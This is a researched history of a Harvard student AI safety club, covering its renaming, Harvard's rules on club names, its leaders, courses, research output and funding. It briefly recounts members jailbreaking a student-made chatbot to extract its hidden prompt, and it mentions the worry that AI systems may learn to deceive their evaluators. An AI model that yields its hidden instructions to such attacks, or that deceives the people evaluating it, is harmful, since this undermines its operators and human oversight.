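# From Harvard AI Safety Team to AI Safety Student Team: the change of name and the group since

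## The Harvard AI Safety Team, 2022 to spring 2023

Harvard undergraduates started the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) in spring 2022 to draw other students into research on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The group still exists and has been called the AI Safety Student Team since 2023. Within its first year it grew from a weekly dinner with about 15 regulars to an organization with an office, retreats and an introductory course. Nearly every figure for that year comes from the organizers, who were writing partly to persuade students elsewhere to copy them.

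These students used the term "AI safety" to mean the effort to keep AI systems from causing catastrophes. They worried most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match people at most kinds of thinking. The field's central technical problem is alignment, or getting a system to pursue what its makers intend. This is hard because developers train a system to maximize some measurable objective, and the system often does so in ways nobody wanted.

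Students organized around the problem because they thought too few people were working on it and that undergraduates, who are still choosing careers, could change that. A guide for organizers from June 2022, *AI safety university groups*, gives the reasoning: leading companies were investing heavily in more general AI and little in making it safe, and most students had never heard of the field, even those interested in AI. The guide counts only 16 university groups with significant AI safety activities at the time, and about 30 by that November. Its entry for Harvard names two effective altruism clubs and no separate safety group. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it; many of its members rank AI among the largest threats to humanity.)

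### The first semester

Alexander (Xander) Davies, a computer science student in the class of 2023, became interested in AI safety through machine learning research, where he encountered arguments that increasingly powerful systems might pose serious risks. When he began recruiting, organizers at Harvard had just spent a full semester on outreach about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin. They had handed out copies of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on the subject, and run reading groups and weekly dinners. Davies individually emailed the people he knew were interested in AI safety and followed up with each, and nearly all of them joined. He credited the earlier outreach with a large part of the group's success, and said it would not have happened without Fiona Pollack, Trevor Levin and a third organizer, Nikola.

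Davies announced the group publicly on 30 June 2022 (the date is given in the EA Forum index *Building the field of AI safety*), about three months after its first meetings. Members met over dinner on Mondays from 5:30 to 7:30 and did not have to prepare. They read in silence for roughly half of each meeting, mostly from printed copies, and then discussed what they had read. The first semester's readings included surveys of alignment research, work on how the networks behind language models compute their answers, and work on the problem of eliciting knowledge from a model. Davies liked the format because it made attendance easy and ensured that everyone in the discussion had done the reading. He also messaged most members before most meetings and made sure the food was good, and he guessed that such small things accounted for a fair amount of the group's success.

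HAIST also ran an introductory reading group that spring, whose participants did the readings at home. It used AGI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum by Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI. In *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups*, a post from January 2023, Davies and Sam Marks, who organized the later introductory course, judged this less effective than reading in the meetings because participants seemed to rush the readings, understood less and had flatter discussions. From autumn 2022 the newcomers read in the meetings too.

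HAIST admitted members by a rough test of whether they were considering a career in alignment. Davies advised other groups to set a similar bar even if it left them with five people. By the end of June he counted more than 15 active members, nearly all of them seriously considering such careers. The test selected for such people, so the count is little evidence of whether the meetings changed anyone's plans.

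### Research before moral appeal

Harvard already had outreach built around effective altruism and existential risk. Davies thought a group devoted to AI safety alone could have a clearer mission and attract a wider range of people, since members would not need to share one moral reason for joining. He wanted them to see the subject as one of the most interesting problems as well as one of the most important, so the website and meetings focused more on research than on general talk of existential risk. This focus also had practical motives. Discussing real papers built skills and gave the group legitimacy, both useful to members looking for technical jobs, and Davies thought the mood was healthier when people were working on a frightening problem instead of only talking about it.

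Some evidence suggests that the narrower subject drew more students. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who had run an existential risk program at Stanford before helping with the Harvard and MIT groups, compared outreach for AI safety and effective altruism in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023; "CB" stands for community building). At MIT, AI safety programs received about five times as many applications as effective altruism programs for a similar amount of outreach. He thought the pattern at Harvard was similar, with a somewhat lower ratio. This is one organizer's recollection, and it doesn't show whether students were responding to the pitch or to the topic. A club about AI would probably have attracted computer science students in 2022 however its founders described it.

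Outsiders could also think the group pitched research for the sake of appearances. *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023) describes how the founder of Stanford's group planned to "funnel" promising recruits through a pipeline while guarding against "reputational hazards", including the field's association with effective altruism. Davies also described a funnel, with more safety researchers at the narrow end. The organizers' guide of June 2022 includes advice to leave AGI and existential risk out of publicity to appear more mainstream.

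The charge has some merit against the wider movement. It fits HAIST less well because Davies published his reasoning and the introductory course opened with several weeks on the risks, so newcomers soon learned what the organizers believed. Jeyapragasan thought, with low confidence, that the most involved students ended up asking how they could most reduce existential risk rather than which problem was most stimulating.

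The founders themselves raised a more awkward objection, that teaching talented students about powerful AI might produce people who go on to build it faster. Davies conceded in June 2022 that members could later do research leading to harmful systems, that speeding up the arrival of AGI would be a serious risk, and that the group might make AGI a bigger topic at Harvard, with effects he could not foresee. His main safeguard was to aim HAIST's engineering training at students who had already completed an introductory course covering the dangers.

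It is hard to tell how well that worked. One of the organizers wrote that December that many of the people who came to the research program were excited about AI but did not care much about safety. Jeyapragasan wrote in 2023 that earlier efforts to build the field had sped up AI significantly, possibly by more than they had helped alignment, but still favored recruiting. Jeyapragasan argued that AI was by then attracting so much attention that student groups added little to the hype, and that one more safety researcher outweighed many additional people working on capabilities. Readers commenting on the post mentioned people from older AI safety programs who had failed to find safety jobs, or had not wanted them, and had gone to work on making AI more capable. The student groups were too new for anyone to have checked what their own graduates went on to do.

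### Autumn 2022

The first members had come from both Harvard and MIT. In autumn 2022 the organizers split the work between HAIST and a sister group, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), and expanded both at once. Davies and seven co-authors reported the results on 2 December in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, which gave only combined figures for the two groups.

More than 230 people applied to the introductory fellowship, a free weekly reading course, and about 130 enrolled in 13 reading groups. About 60 were still attending when the report came out. They included graduate students and postdocs as well as undergraduates. Two smaller fellowships on AI governance kept 14 of their 15 participants. A research program paired 20 students with mentors. Two retreats brought together 85 different people, including mentors and guests from AI companies, research groups and Open Philanthropy,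 the grantmaker that became HAIST's main known funder. HAIST also opened an office and soon held almost all of its meetings there. The organizers considered the office one of the best things they had done.

More than a dozen organizers each put in over ten hours a week, and several gave the groups most of their working time. All but one of the reading group facilitators had researched the topic they taught, and most were doctoral students. The authors warned that smaller groups would not have this capacity. Harvard could not count on keeping it either, because students did so much of the work.

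More than half of those who enrolled had stopped coming by December. The January post gives a lower attrition rate, around 40 percent, in a passage about participants' ratings of the Harvard reading groups. If that figure is for Harvard alone, the two numbers are consistent with the organizers' statement that MIT lost significantly more people. Group size may have contributed to the attrition. The June 2022 guide recommends four to six participants per group, but the autumn groups averaged ten, and a commenter from Stanford asked whether their size had driven people away.

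Those who stayed rated the course 8.6 out of 10. When asked how far they were considering a career in AI safety, they gave an average answer of 7.4, compared with 4.7 in the survey at the start. According to the January post, part of this rise probably came from selection, since the people who lost interest were no longer there to answer. If 40 percent left and nobody changed their mind, the leavers would have had to start at an average of about 0.65 out of 10 to produce the whole rise. That seems too low for people who had applied to a course on AI safety, so some real change of mind is likely. But only about 45 percent of participants answered the first survey and 65 percent the second, and if the keenest were the most likely to answer the second, the true shift was smaller.

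Much of the organizers' own list of mistakes concerned MIT. MAIA had started its programs late, fewer people joined with friends than at Harvard, and meetings moved from classroom to classroom because the group had no office. At both universities, the organizers had put too much effort into newcomers and too little into people who were already committed. They had meant to spend more of the semester on engineering skills and research, but had so many strong applicants that they gave more attention to the introductory course. The research program did not start until late October, so most of its students did little research. Organizers often did not know who was doing what.

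The organizers also regretted the order of the curriculum. Many fellows named recent work on the inner workings of neural networks as their favorite part, but it came in weeks seven and eight, after a good share of the participants had left. They planned to move technical material forward. This was in some tension with advice one organizer gave in the comments, that spending the first several weeks on safety let people who cared only about AI drop out before the technical part. The same organizer was not very worried, believing that most of the technical readings could do little to advance AI.

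On the day of the update, Jeyapragasan, Levin, Davies and one other organizer published *Announcing the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) is a nonprofit that supports students in the area who want careers in AI safety. It immediately advertised full-time jobs and planned a machine learning bootcamp for January 2023. CBAI later became the fiscal sponsor of both student groups, receiving and managing money for them. MAIA describes CBAI as its parent organization, and Open Philanthropy later paid for HAIST's office space through CBAI. The arrangement was clearly useful for a club whose leaders graduate, because CBAI could employ those who stayed.

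### March 2023

Makanaka Nyandoro profiled the group for The Harvard Crimson on 22 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, when public worry about AI was rising. HAIST then had 35 members from Harvard and MIT and a fellowship of roughly 50 other students. Its research included new methods for detecting anomalous behavior by AI systems and a project to locate the components of a system that produce a given behavior. The director, Davies, and his deputy, Max Nadeau, wrote in a joint statement that researchers had made AI more powerful much faster than they had learned to understand it, and that future systems might learn to deceive the people evaluating them. Nadeau added that economic or military competition could push developers to release dangerous models early.

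The figure of 50 fellows is not directly comparable with the autumn's 130, which included MIT. AI Safety Student Team's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, a later page by the Harvard group, reports over a hundred applications each semester, with about half accepted. At that rate, 50 would be an ordinary intake for Harvard alone. Membership is easier to compare, and it had roughly doubled from about 15 the previous June to 35. Nyandoro quoted nobody from outside HAIST, so the headcount probably came from its leaders.

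Davies and Nadeau were both in the class of 2023, so HAIST would lose its founder and his deputy in the same spring. Davies went on to lead the red team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, where he and his colleagues attack the safeguards of new AI models to find their weaknesses. He chose the post over a technology job in San Francisco and still held it in May 2026, when The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) appeared. MATS's profile *Xander Davies* also lists a doctorate in progress at Oxford. Nadeau joined the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, in October 2023. He works there on technical AI safety, according to Coefficient Giving's *Max Nadeau*.

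## The change of name in 2023 and Harvard's rules

The Harvard AI Safety Team became the AI Safety Student Team (AISST) between 22 March and 16 October 2023, probably by 29 September. Neither the group nor its leaders seem to have explained the change publicly. The most likely reason is a Harvard rule on student clubs' use of the university's name. The old name broke that rule, and the Dean of Students Office (DSO), which recognizes undergraduate clubs, had begun enforcing it more firmly in February 2023. This is an inference from timing and wording, since no known document connects the rule to the group.

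### Dating the change

The earlier limit comes from The Harvard Crimson's profile, which used the old name throughout. Davies, the founder, also used it when he wrote to the newspaper that "HAIST is an attempt to create the intellectual community" he had once wanted for himself.

On 29 September the group's communications director, Chinmay Deshpande, emailed another student club to object to its chatbot imitating Harvard's president. Kim and Martinez, in *AI Model Based on Harvard President Gay Allegedly Included Instructions Invoking Racist Stereotypes*, described the email as coming from AISST, but at first gave the full name as the "Harvard AI Student Safety Team". Without "Harvard", that name has the same initials as the correct one, so the reporters had probably picked up "AISST" from the group and expanded it incorrectly. September is therefore a reasonable date for the new name. On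 16 October the Crimson corrected the name to the AI Safety Student Team and added that the group was "not at present a recognized student group".

The old name kept appearing for years. Open Philanthropy still used it in the title of a November 2023 grant, which it described as money to lease office space for HAIST. In May 2024, AISST's web page *Technical AI Safety Fellowship* used the new name in its main text, but a line further down invited experienced readers to get involved "with HAIST". The group's site still had that line in February 2026, along with a contact address at haist.ai. A newer address, aisst.ai, appears in MAIA's call for applications for summer 2026. "HAIST" in a document from after autumn 2023 is therefore poor evidence that the group still went by that name.

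### What the rule required

Harvard's governing board adopted a policy on the use of the university's name in 1998. According to the Harvard Trademark Program's *Frequently Asked Questions on Use of Harvard's Name* (2024), an activity may use "Harvard" alone in its name only if faculty from at least three of the university's schools help govern it and it reports to university-wide officers. Student clubs do not meet these conditions, so Harvard College, the undergraduate school, has a separate formula for their names.

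The Harvard College Dean of Students Office's *Student Organization Resource Guide* (2023), which covers the 2022–23 academic year, gives the formula for a new club, or one asking to change its name, that wants to include "Harvard". The name must contain either "Harvard Undergraduate" or both "Harvard College" and "Student" (or "Students"). A club that leaves "Harvard" out does not have to follow the formula, but it may not use any of the university's trademarks, including the name "Harvard", and its constitution must say so. The office's staff approve every name, and the Trademark Program must also approve those containing "Harvard". Harvard College's web page *Student Organization Name* had the same formula in July 2026.

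A shortened name has to drop the word "Harvard" altogether. The Harvard Undergraduate Journalism Club, for example, may call itself the "Journalism Club" or "HUJC" on campus, but not the "Harvard Journalism Club".

The table tests the group's names against the formula, along with two names that it could have chosen instead.

| Name | Result under the College's formula |
|---|---|
| Harvard AI Safety Team | Fails: "Harvard" appears without "Undergraduate", or "College" and "Student" |
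| Harvard Undergraduate AI Safety Team (hypothetical) | Passes |
| Harvard College AI Safety Student Team (hypothetical) | Passes |
| AI Safety Student Team | Formula does not apply, because "Harvard" is absent |
| AI Safety Student Team at Harvard | Unclear |

Clubs that predate 1998 may keep names that break the formula, but this group began in 2022, so its old name was not exempt. A stranger could easily take a "Harvard AI Safety Team" for university staff, which is the kind of mistake the policy was meant to prevent.

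The last name in the table, "AI Safety Student Team at Harvard", is the group's own styling and appears in AISST's *Our Mission*. A handout from the Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research center at Harvard, also uses it. Harvard College's *Social Media & Website Content* allows "at Harvard" as a geographic phrase for campus activities if the surrounding words make clear that a student organization is running them. But this allowance is in the rules for event names and may not apply to club names. The rules are also hard to reconcile. They bar clubs without "Harvard" in their names from using the word "in any context", yet Harvard College's *Articulation of Affiliation* recommends that such clubs describe themselves as "a student-run organization at Harvard College". Presumably the ban is meant to cover branding but not plain description.

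All of these rules were written for clubs that are recognized or seeking recognition. The Dean of Students Office lists permission to use the Harvard name as a benefit of recognition, so an unrecognized group had no permission to use the name in any form. Harvard Law School is more explicit, and bars its own student groups from using "Harvard" or implying a connection with the university until the school approves them. If HAIST was unrecognized in spring 2023, as AISST was that October, adding "Undergraduate" to its name would not have been enough, and dropping "Harvard" was the only remedy the students could carry out by themselves.

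### A club with graduate students

Both permitted forms describe an undergraduate club, but this group was never purely undergraduate. Stephen Casper, a member in March 2023, was an MIT graduate student. AISST's *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online*, from May 2025, calls the organization "a group of undergrad and grad students at Harvard".

"Harvard Undergraduate AI Safety Team" would have misdescribed such a membership and might have put some people off. When the College's film society became the Harvard Undergraduate Film Club around the same time, its president, Aidin Kamali, told the Crimson that the new name "might unfortunately turn away grad students". The alternative with "Harvard College" and "Student" has much the same problem, because the College teaches only undergraduates, while "Student" alone covers everyone.

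The membership rules were probably a larger obstacle to recognition than the name. An independent student organization, the usual kind of recognized club, needs at least ten undergraduate members, an undergraduate majority, and officers who are all undergraduates. Graduate students from Harvard's other schools may join, but people from outside the university may only take part in activities. HAIST could perhaps have met the undergraduate requirements, but its members from MIT would have had to give up their membership. The DSO also requires a club to make its decisions without obligation to any parent organization. AISST's donation page describes the group as "hosted at" CBAI, its fiscal sponsor, so the students might have had to show that CBAI did not direct them.

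Harvard has another route for groups that span several schools. Harvard University's *University-wide Student Group Handbook* (2023) requires at least 20 enrolled students from three schools, officers from three schools, and a Harvard department or center to act as an administrative home. The group's name must include "Student" and either "Harvard" or "Harvard University". This route would suit a mixed membership better, but the university approves few of these groups and makes them reapply every year. It also does not let a College student be president, which would have ruled out a leader like Davies. Nothing indicates that the group tried this route.

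### Enforcement, then a freeze

The naming rule was about 25 years old when the DSO took it up again. In The Harvard Crimson's *Renewed Restrictions on Harvard Branding Guidelines to Affect Some Prominent Clubs* (February 2023), associate dean Jason Meier said the request was "not new, but there is more of an urgency". Several clubs had recently changed their names or were about to. The Harvard College Open Data Project, whose name lacked the word "Student", was looking for one that complied. A month later, Makanaka Nyandoro, one of the two reporters on that story, profiled the Harvard AI Safety Team under that name, which broke the rule, so the group evidently did not change it at once.

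In April the DSO proposed to temporarily stop accepting new clubs. The Harvard Crimson reported that it already oversaw more than 500 and was receiving 80 to 100 applications a year, whereas the peer institutions it was studying approved around 20. Meier said that space, money and advising had not kept pace, and would not say how likely the pause was. The pause lasted through the 2023–24 academic year, while the DSO and Harvard's risk management office audited existing clubs after a series of financial scandals. The audit cut the number of recognized groups from more than 470 to 366, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard DSO Unveils New Club Registration Process After Year-Long Freeze*.

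Applications reopened in September 2024. Clubs had to submit a constitution, a mission statement and an account of their effect on campus, and then attend three training sessions. *Harvard DSO Begins Approving New Student Organizations Following Year-Long Club Freeze* (King and Mattox, February 2025) reported the first approvals since spring 2023. One applicant said the DSO had stressed longevity because too many clubs shut down when their founders graduated.

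The ordinary route to recognition therefore closed at about the time AISST took its new name, and it stayed closed for more than a year. Clubs backed by an academic department could still apply during the pause. The DSO told the founder of a steelpan ensemble that this was the easiest way to gain recognition, and his group succeeded that way. AISST could in principle also have sought a sponsoring department, but there is no sign that it did.

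### Operating without recognition

Under Harvard College's handbook, unrecognized groups are "not permitted to conduct any activity at Harvard", a policy that Rakesh Khurana, then the outgoing dean of the College, reaffirmed in spring 2025. The Harvard Crimson reported that they cannot reserve certain rooms, apply for money from the student government or use Harvard mailing lists. Recognized groups also get a place at the autumn club fair and permission to put up posters. A rule quoted in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard New Rules for Campus Use* (2024) generally forbids Harvard organizations to co-sponsor campus events with unrecognized student groups, so partnering with a recognized club is not an easy way around these limits.

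In practice, Harvard was less strict than its rules. Unrecognized groups supporting Kamala Harris and a socialist candidate in the 2024 election held events in Harvard buildings, and the university seldom disciplined the organizers of outdoor events. It did respond swiftly to protests inside libraries and classrooms.

AISST was better placed than most clubs to do without recognition. It met in its own office in Harvard Square and received money through CBAI, so it did not need the College's rooms or funds. Mailing lists and the club fair were harder to replace, and they matter to a group that recruits new students every year. AISST also lacked the right to use the Harvard name, which probably made some difference to applicants and outside speakers.

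### Why the name changed

The students made two edits to the old name, and the reasons for them may differ. They removed "Harvard" and they added "Student".

A wish to comply with the rule explains the removal well. The DSO had made the rule a priority, other clubs were changing their names in the same months, and HAIST's name clearly broke it. The Crimson's correction fits this explanation, since the same sentence removed "Harvard" from the name and said the group was not recognized. But the correction is weak evidence of what AISST wanted. On the same day, the newspaper added a clarification that favored the club behind the chatbot, so that club, or the DSO, which was in contact with it, may have requested the changes.

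This explanation has some difficulties. No source shows that the DSO ever contacted HAIST, and the office's usual penalties, such as probation or loss of recognition, do not threaten an unrecognized group. The group also kept using haist.ai after the name change, even though the DSO wants a club's web address to match its name or initials and "haist" no longer did. Students eager to satisfy the office would probably have replaced the address sooner, though they may have put it off because moving a website is a nuisance.

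Complying with Harvard's rules did not require adding "Student", since the group could have become the "AI Safety Team". The leaders may have added the word because they were preparing to apply for recognition. Under the DSO's rule on short forms, a club officially named "Harvard College AI Safety Student Team" would become exactly "AI Safety Student Team". The university-wide route also requires "Student", as do Harvard Medical School's *HMS Student Organization Name Guidelines*, so the word would have been useful almost anywhere the group applied. The freeze counts against this explanation, but less than it might seem to, because leaders choosing a name in spring or early summer 2023 could still have hoped to apply that autumn.

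They may also just have wanted people to know they were students. "AI Safety Team" sounds like a department at a technology company, and "Student" corrects that impression while including the graduate members. This motive is hard to separate from compliance, because Harvard's rule is meant to make clear that student activities are not the university's own.

The group more likely than not dropped "Harvard" to comply with the university's rules, or at least out of caution about using its name. The evidence gives little reason to prefer either of the two explanations for adding "Student", and both could be true. The students who took over from Davies and Nadeau may also have had other reasons that were never made public.

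A message from the DSO or the Trademark Program to the group between February and September 2023 would show that the group changed its name to comply with Harvard's rules. A draft constitution or application with a full official name would show that the leaders were preparing to seek recognition. Archived copies of haist.ai from that spring and summer could help date the change. A change in April would suggest that the enforcement drive prompted it. A change in September would make an imminent application unlikely, because the pause had already begun. Deshpande and Nikola Jurkovic, the deputy director that autumn, would probably remember the reason.

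## New leaders, programs and money, autumn 2023 to spring 2025

AISST kept its office, its courses and its main funder after Davies and Nadeau graduated in spring 2023. Students from the class of 2025 ran it for most of the next two years, and its reported membership grew to about 60. By October 2024 Open Philanthropy had recommended about $950,000 for the Harvard group's own office and running costs, plus larger sums shared with MAIA.

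### The class of 2025

Gabriel Wu had probably succeeded Davies as director by autumn 2023, though someone else could have led the group for a semester first. Kim and Martinez quoted Deshpande, the communications director, and Jurkovic, the deputy director, that autumn but did not name a director. Wu was director by March 2024, Jurkovic was his deputy that year, and no one else is named as director in the months between.

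Wu studied mathematics and computer science and had expected to go into academia. In *Strategic Planning*, Harvard Magazine's profile of his fellow student Naomi Bashkansky, he said that she had talked him out of it in 2023 by arguing that he was one of the few people able to make a difference to AI and so had a duty to try. Wu then planned a career in AI safety, and MATS now lists him as an alignment researcher at OpenAI. This is the clearest known case from these years of one member changing another's plans, though it is Wu's own recollection and one friend's argument is rarely the only cause. Bashkansky was the group's director of technical programs. Jurkovic interned in the summer of 2024 at METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own, and later joined its staff, according to METR's *Nikola Jurkovic*.

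All three belonged to the class of 2025, so AISST again stood to lose its leaders in a single spring. Wu was still director in autumn 2024. It is not clear who took over from him, or whether they did so before he graduated. Older members may have provided some continuity. Claudio Mayrink Verdun says on the *mentorship* page of his website that he is AISST's technical development lead and mentors students on research projects. He was a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard's engineering school, so he did not have to leave when an undergraduate class graduated.

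The figure of about 60 members, including undergraduates and graduate students, comes from the magazine's March 2024 profile. A year earlier the Crimson had counted 35, some of them from MIT, and had listed about 50 introductory fellows separately. The magazine gave no separate number for fellows, so part of the growth may come from a looser count. AISST itself used the word "member" broadly, and in autumn 2024 applied it to a graduate who had moved to Stanford and a researcher at Anthropic.

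The magazine also reported that the group was still unrecognized and that its leaders hoped to gain recognition soon, although the DSO was not accepting most new clubs that year. This is modest evidence that they had added "Student" to the name with an application in mind, but they could have started hoping for recognition after the name changed.

### ClaudineGPT

The group's first known public intervention under the new name was an email Deshpande sent on 29 September 2023. That day, the AI branch of the Harvard Computer Society, another student organization, had released a chatbot called ClaudineGPT to mark Claudine Gay's inauguration as Harvard's president. It also released a "Slightly Sassier" version.

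Chatbots like ClaudineGPT run on a language model with a hidden prompt that tells it how to behave. Members of AISST, including Jurkovic, tried to make ClaudineGPT reveal its prompt by jailbreaking it, which means giving it commands designed to get around its restrictions. Several attempts produced the line "Claudine is always extremely angry and sassy". Deshpande wrote that the model risked spreading racist tropes and asked its makers to take it down. He later told the Crimson that it seemed to play on stereotypes of Black women in particular.

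The AI branch replied the next day that ClaudineGPT was satire, that it had meant no offense and that the model was already offline. The branch had announced that the chatbot would be available for one day only, and both versions were gone by midnight. The Crimson later clarified that AISST's request had not caused the takedown. The Computer Society's board said it had no direct involvement in the project and would hold an internal review, and the DSO contacted the society about following university policies. It is unknown whether AISST's complaint prompted either step.

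AISST had fairly good evidence about the prompt. Language models sometimes invent a prompt when asked for one, but they are less likely to invent the same sentence repeatedly. In the passages the Crimson quoted, the chatbot's makers defended the joke and did not deny the instruction.

The complaint was unusual for a group whose stated mission is to reduce catastrophic risks, since it concerned a demeaning portrayal of one person. Jurkovic also used the newspaper's attention to make a more typical argument, writing that Harvard should invest about as much in AI safety research as in all its other AI research combined.

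### Courses and workshops

The introductory fellowship remained the main way into the group. Its technical version met for two hours a week for eight weeks, over lunch or dinner in the Harvard Square office. The topics AISST lists include the inner workings of neural networks, training from human feedback, tests for dangerous capabilities, and goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but causes unintended behavior in new situations. Most fellows came from Harvard, and the organizers sometimes sorted them into groups by experience.

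The policy version seems to have grown much more. In autumn 2022, the Harvard and MIT groups together had 15 people in their governance fellowships. By spring 2025, AISST reported over 100 applicants to its *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* and an acceptance rate of about half. It did not say whether these figures covered one semester or several, so 50 policy fellows at a time is a guess at the maximum. Fellows discussed how regulators could audit advanced AI systems and whether controls built into computer chips could stop malicious actors from making powerful models. Past fellows had come from Harvard's law, business and government schools as well as the College and doctoral programs.

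Bashkansky helped run the technical reading group and led a weekend machine learning course for members who lacked the skills to start research. The 2022 organizers thought they had neglected this kind of training. The group also held regular member meetings. Wu and Bashkansky argued that the group could keep up with a fast-moving subject better than Harvard's classes, and Wu said that no class treated the problem the way AISST did.

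AISST continued to run workshops with MAIA where newcomers met researchers. CAIAC, a student AI safety group at Columbia, described one in Essex Woods, Massachusetts, in April 2025. Students from Boston University and Georgia Tech also attended. The speakers were professors David Bau of Northeastern and Brad Knox of the University of Texas, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. The Anthropic speaker, Sam Marks, had organized HAIST's introductory course. Later that month, AISST and MAIA held a social for students from five universities in the region.

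In spring 2025 AISST also ran a series of events with the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research center. The center's *Student Leaders In AI* calls its partner the "AI Student Safety Team", nearly the same mistake the Crimson made in 2023. Harvard's rules generally forbade such events with unrecognized student groups. Either AISST had gained recognition by then or the center did not apply the rule strictly.

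### A survey of Harvard undergraduates

Wu and Jurkovic also published the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* with Shikoh Hirabayashi and Rishab Jain in June 2024. Wu, who led the project, describes it as the first Harvard survey of student views on AI. The Decoder's *Harvard study shows LLMs are already deeply rooted in students' daily lives* credited the survey to the Harvard Undergraduate Association, the College's student government, so it was not purely an AISST project.

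Almost 90 percent of respondents used generative AI, most of them at least once a week. About a quarter of users had begun to use it instead of going to office hours and doing the required reading. Half the respondents worried that AI would hurt their job prospects, and more than half wanted Harvard to offer more classes on its future impact. About 40 percent agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A similar share expected AI systems to surpass humans in almost all respects within 30 years.

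The team offered gift cards, received 326 responses and cut them to 273. Some groups of students were over-represented among the respondents. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of five or six percentage points, but students chose whether to take part, and those who used AI heavily or had strong opinions about it were probably more willing. Gift cards attract people who do not care about the topic, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

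The finding on use is the most reliable, because only a very unrepresentative sample could make a minority habit look nearly universal. The result on extinction is weaker. The question echoes a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, which hundreds of experts signed and AISST displays on its website. People tend to agree with a serious-sounding sentence when they give up nothing by agreeing, and respondents did not have to choose between this priority and others. The demand for more classes also suited AISST, whose leaders were already saying that Harvard taught too little about the subject. These concerns don't show that the answers are false, but a survey by people with no position on the matter would have been more persuasive.

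### The research list of summer 2024

That autumn AISST (2024) announced that its members had released over 24 technical papers and policy works since 1 June, including the survey. The announcement describes 25 works, counting an article by METR about testing that Jurkovic had helped with.

Some of the work was directly about AI safety. Rowan Wang, from the class of 2027, contributed to a paper on "circuit breakers" for language models. A circuit breaker detects patterns inside the model that are associated with harmful output and diverts the model toward something harmless. Developers often try to block harmful requests, but attackers can get around this by rewording them. Circuit breakers do not depend on the wording, so they have a better chance of stopping new kinds of attack.

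Oam Patel, who had organized the 2022 research program, worked on a study of what chatbots infer about their users. Using simple statistical tools, the researchers could read estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a model's internal activity. Altering these estimates influenced the model's answers, even when the user's words stayed the same. When the researchers set socioeconomic status to low, for example, the model became more likely to recommend cheap flights.

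In policy, Carson Ezell was a first author of a paper on outside audits of AI companies. Auditors often see only a system's inputs and outputs. The paper argued that these are not enough to establish whether the system is safe, and that auditors also need access to its internal workings and information about how the company trained it.

Other items had little to do with AISST's mission. Verdun's three papers on uncertainty in the analysis of MRI scans are useful medical research but have no obvious connection to catastrophic risks from AI. One, on working out how confident a reader can be in each pixel of an image, won a student paper prize at a leading signal processing conference.

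The authors' affiliations matter more for judging the total. On 14 of the 25 works, no listed member was a Harvard College student or a graduate of that spring. Verdun, Marks and Ekdeep Singh Lubana contributed to 12. Verdun was a postdoc, Marks worked at Anthropic and Lubana had a doctorate from the University of Michigan, so they would very likely have published without a student club. At least some of the influence went from Marks to the club, since he had brought research experience to HAIST when it was new.

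The other 11 works are better evidence for the group, and they are a respectable number for a club of about 60. But undergraduates did much of this research with outside teams, and papers that appear in June usually began months before. AISST may have introduced these students to the subject or to their mentors, or it may have attracted students who were already going into the field. Telling which would require comparing its members with similar rejected applicants. The list also leaves out the work of many members who spent the summer in policy jobs that do not lead to publications.

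### Who paid for it

Open Philanthropy recommended every known grant for the group's office and running costs. The first went to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, and the rest to CBAI.

| Date | Amount | Recipient | Purpose | Share for Harvard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | $250,000 | Centre for Effective Altruism | Rent and refurbish a temporary office for one year | All |
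| 2023, after March (inferred) | $550,000 | CBAI | AI safety education and outreach for Harvard students | All |
| November 2023 | $151,678 | CBAI | Lease office space | All |
| Unknown | $387,741 | CBAI | Outreach and education, including support for the Harvard and MIT groups | Unknown |
| October 2024 | $1,170,000 | CBAI | Operating costs of AISST and MAIA | Unknown |

The amounts and purposes come from the funder's announcements, including Open Philanthropy's on the first office and Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* on the October 2024 grant. Good Ventures is a foundation that pays for grants Open Philanthropy recommends. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism*, a copy of the funder's database, gives the date of the first grant. Open Philanthropy's announcement of the $550,000 is undated but mentions earlier support in March 2023. Grantable's *Cambridge Boston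 Alignment Initiative Inc*, which compiles tax filings, lists a payment of that amount to CBAI in 2023.

The three grants for Harvard alone come to $951,678. Another $1,557,741 supported both universities' groups, and the undated Open Philanthropy grant included in that sum also supported other CBAI programs, so adding the two totals would overstate what AISST received. MAIA also had its own funding. Good Ventures reports $612,470 for MAIA's operations and office in December 2023, and Open Philanthropy reports a separate $143,751 for office space. The table also omits grants for particular projects, such as one that Longterm Wiki lists under January 2023 for machine learning bootcamps and a student research program, and a later one for a conference in 2025.

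Nobody has published how the two groups divided the $1,170,000. The sum is very close to the combined $550,000 for Harvard and $612,470 for MAIA, so it probably renewed both groups' funding at about the same level. If so, AISST's share was a little over $500,000. The earlier grant of $550,000 was about $9,200 for each of the 60 members reported in March 2024, although introductory fellows and other students also benefited.

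The grants made AISST less dependent on Harvard but much more dependent on Open Philanthropy. If they stopped, the reading groups could probably continue in classrooms or dining halls, but AISST would struggle to keep its office.

CBAI's support was probably less varied than it looks in tax filings. Grantable lists three funders for 2023 and 2024. The largest by far is the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, with about $2.4 million. That foundation manages money for other donors, and its $550,000 payment in 2023 matches the grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for Harvard students. The other two are Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy's Action Fund. The filings would not show gifts from individuals, but Harvard Magazine described the group's office and operations as funded by a single philanthropic donor.

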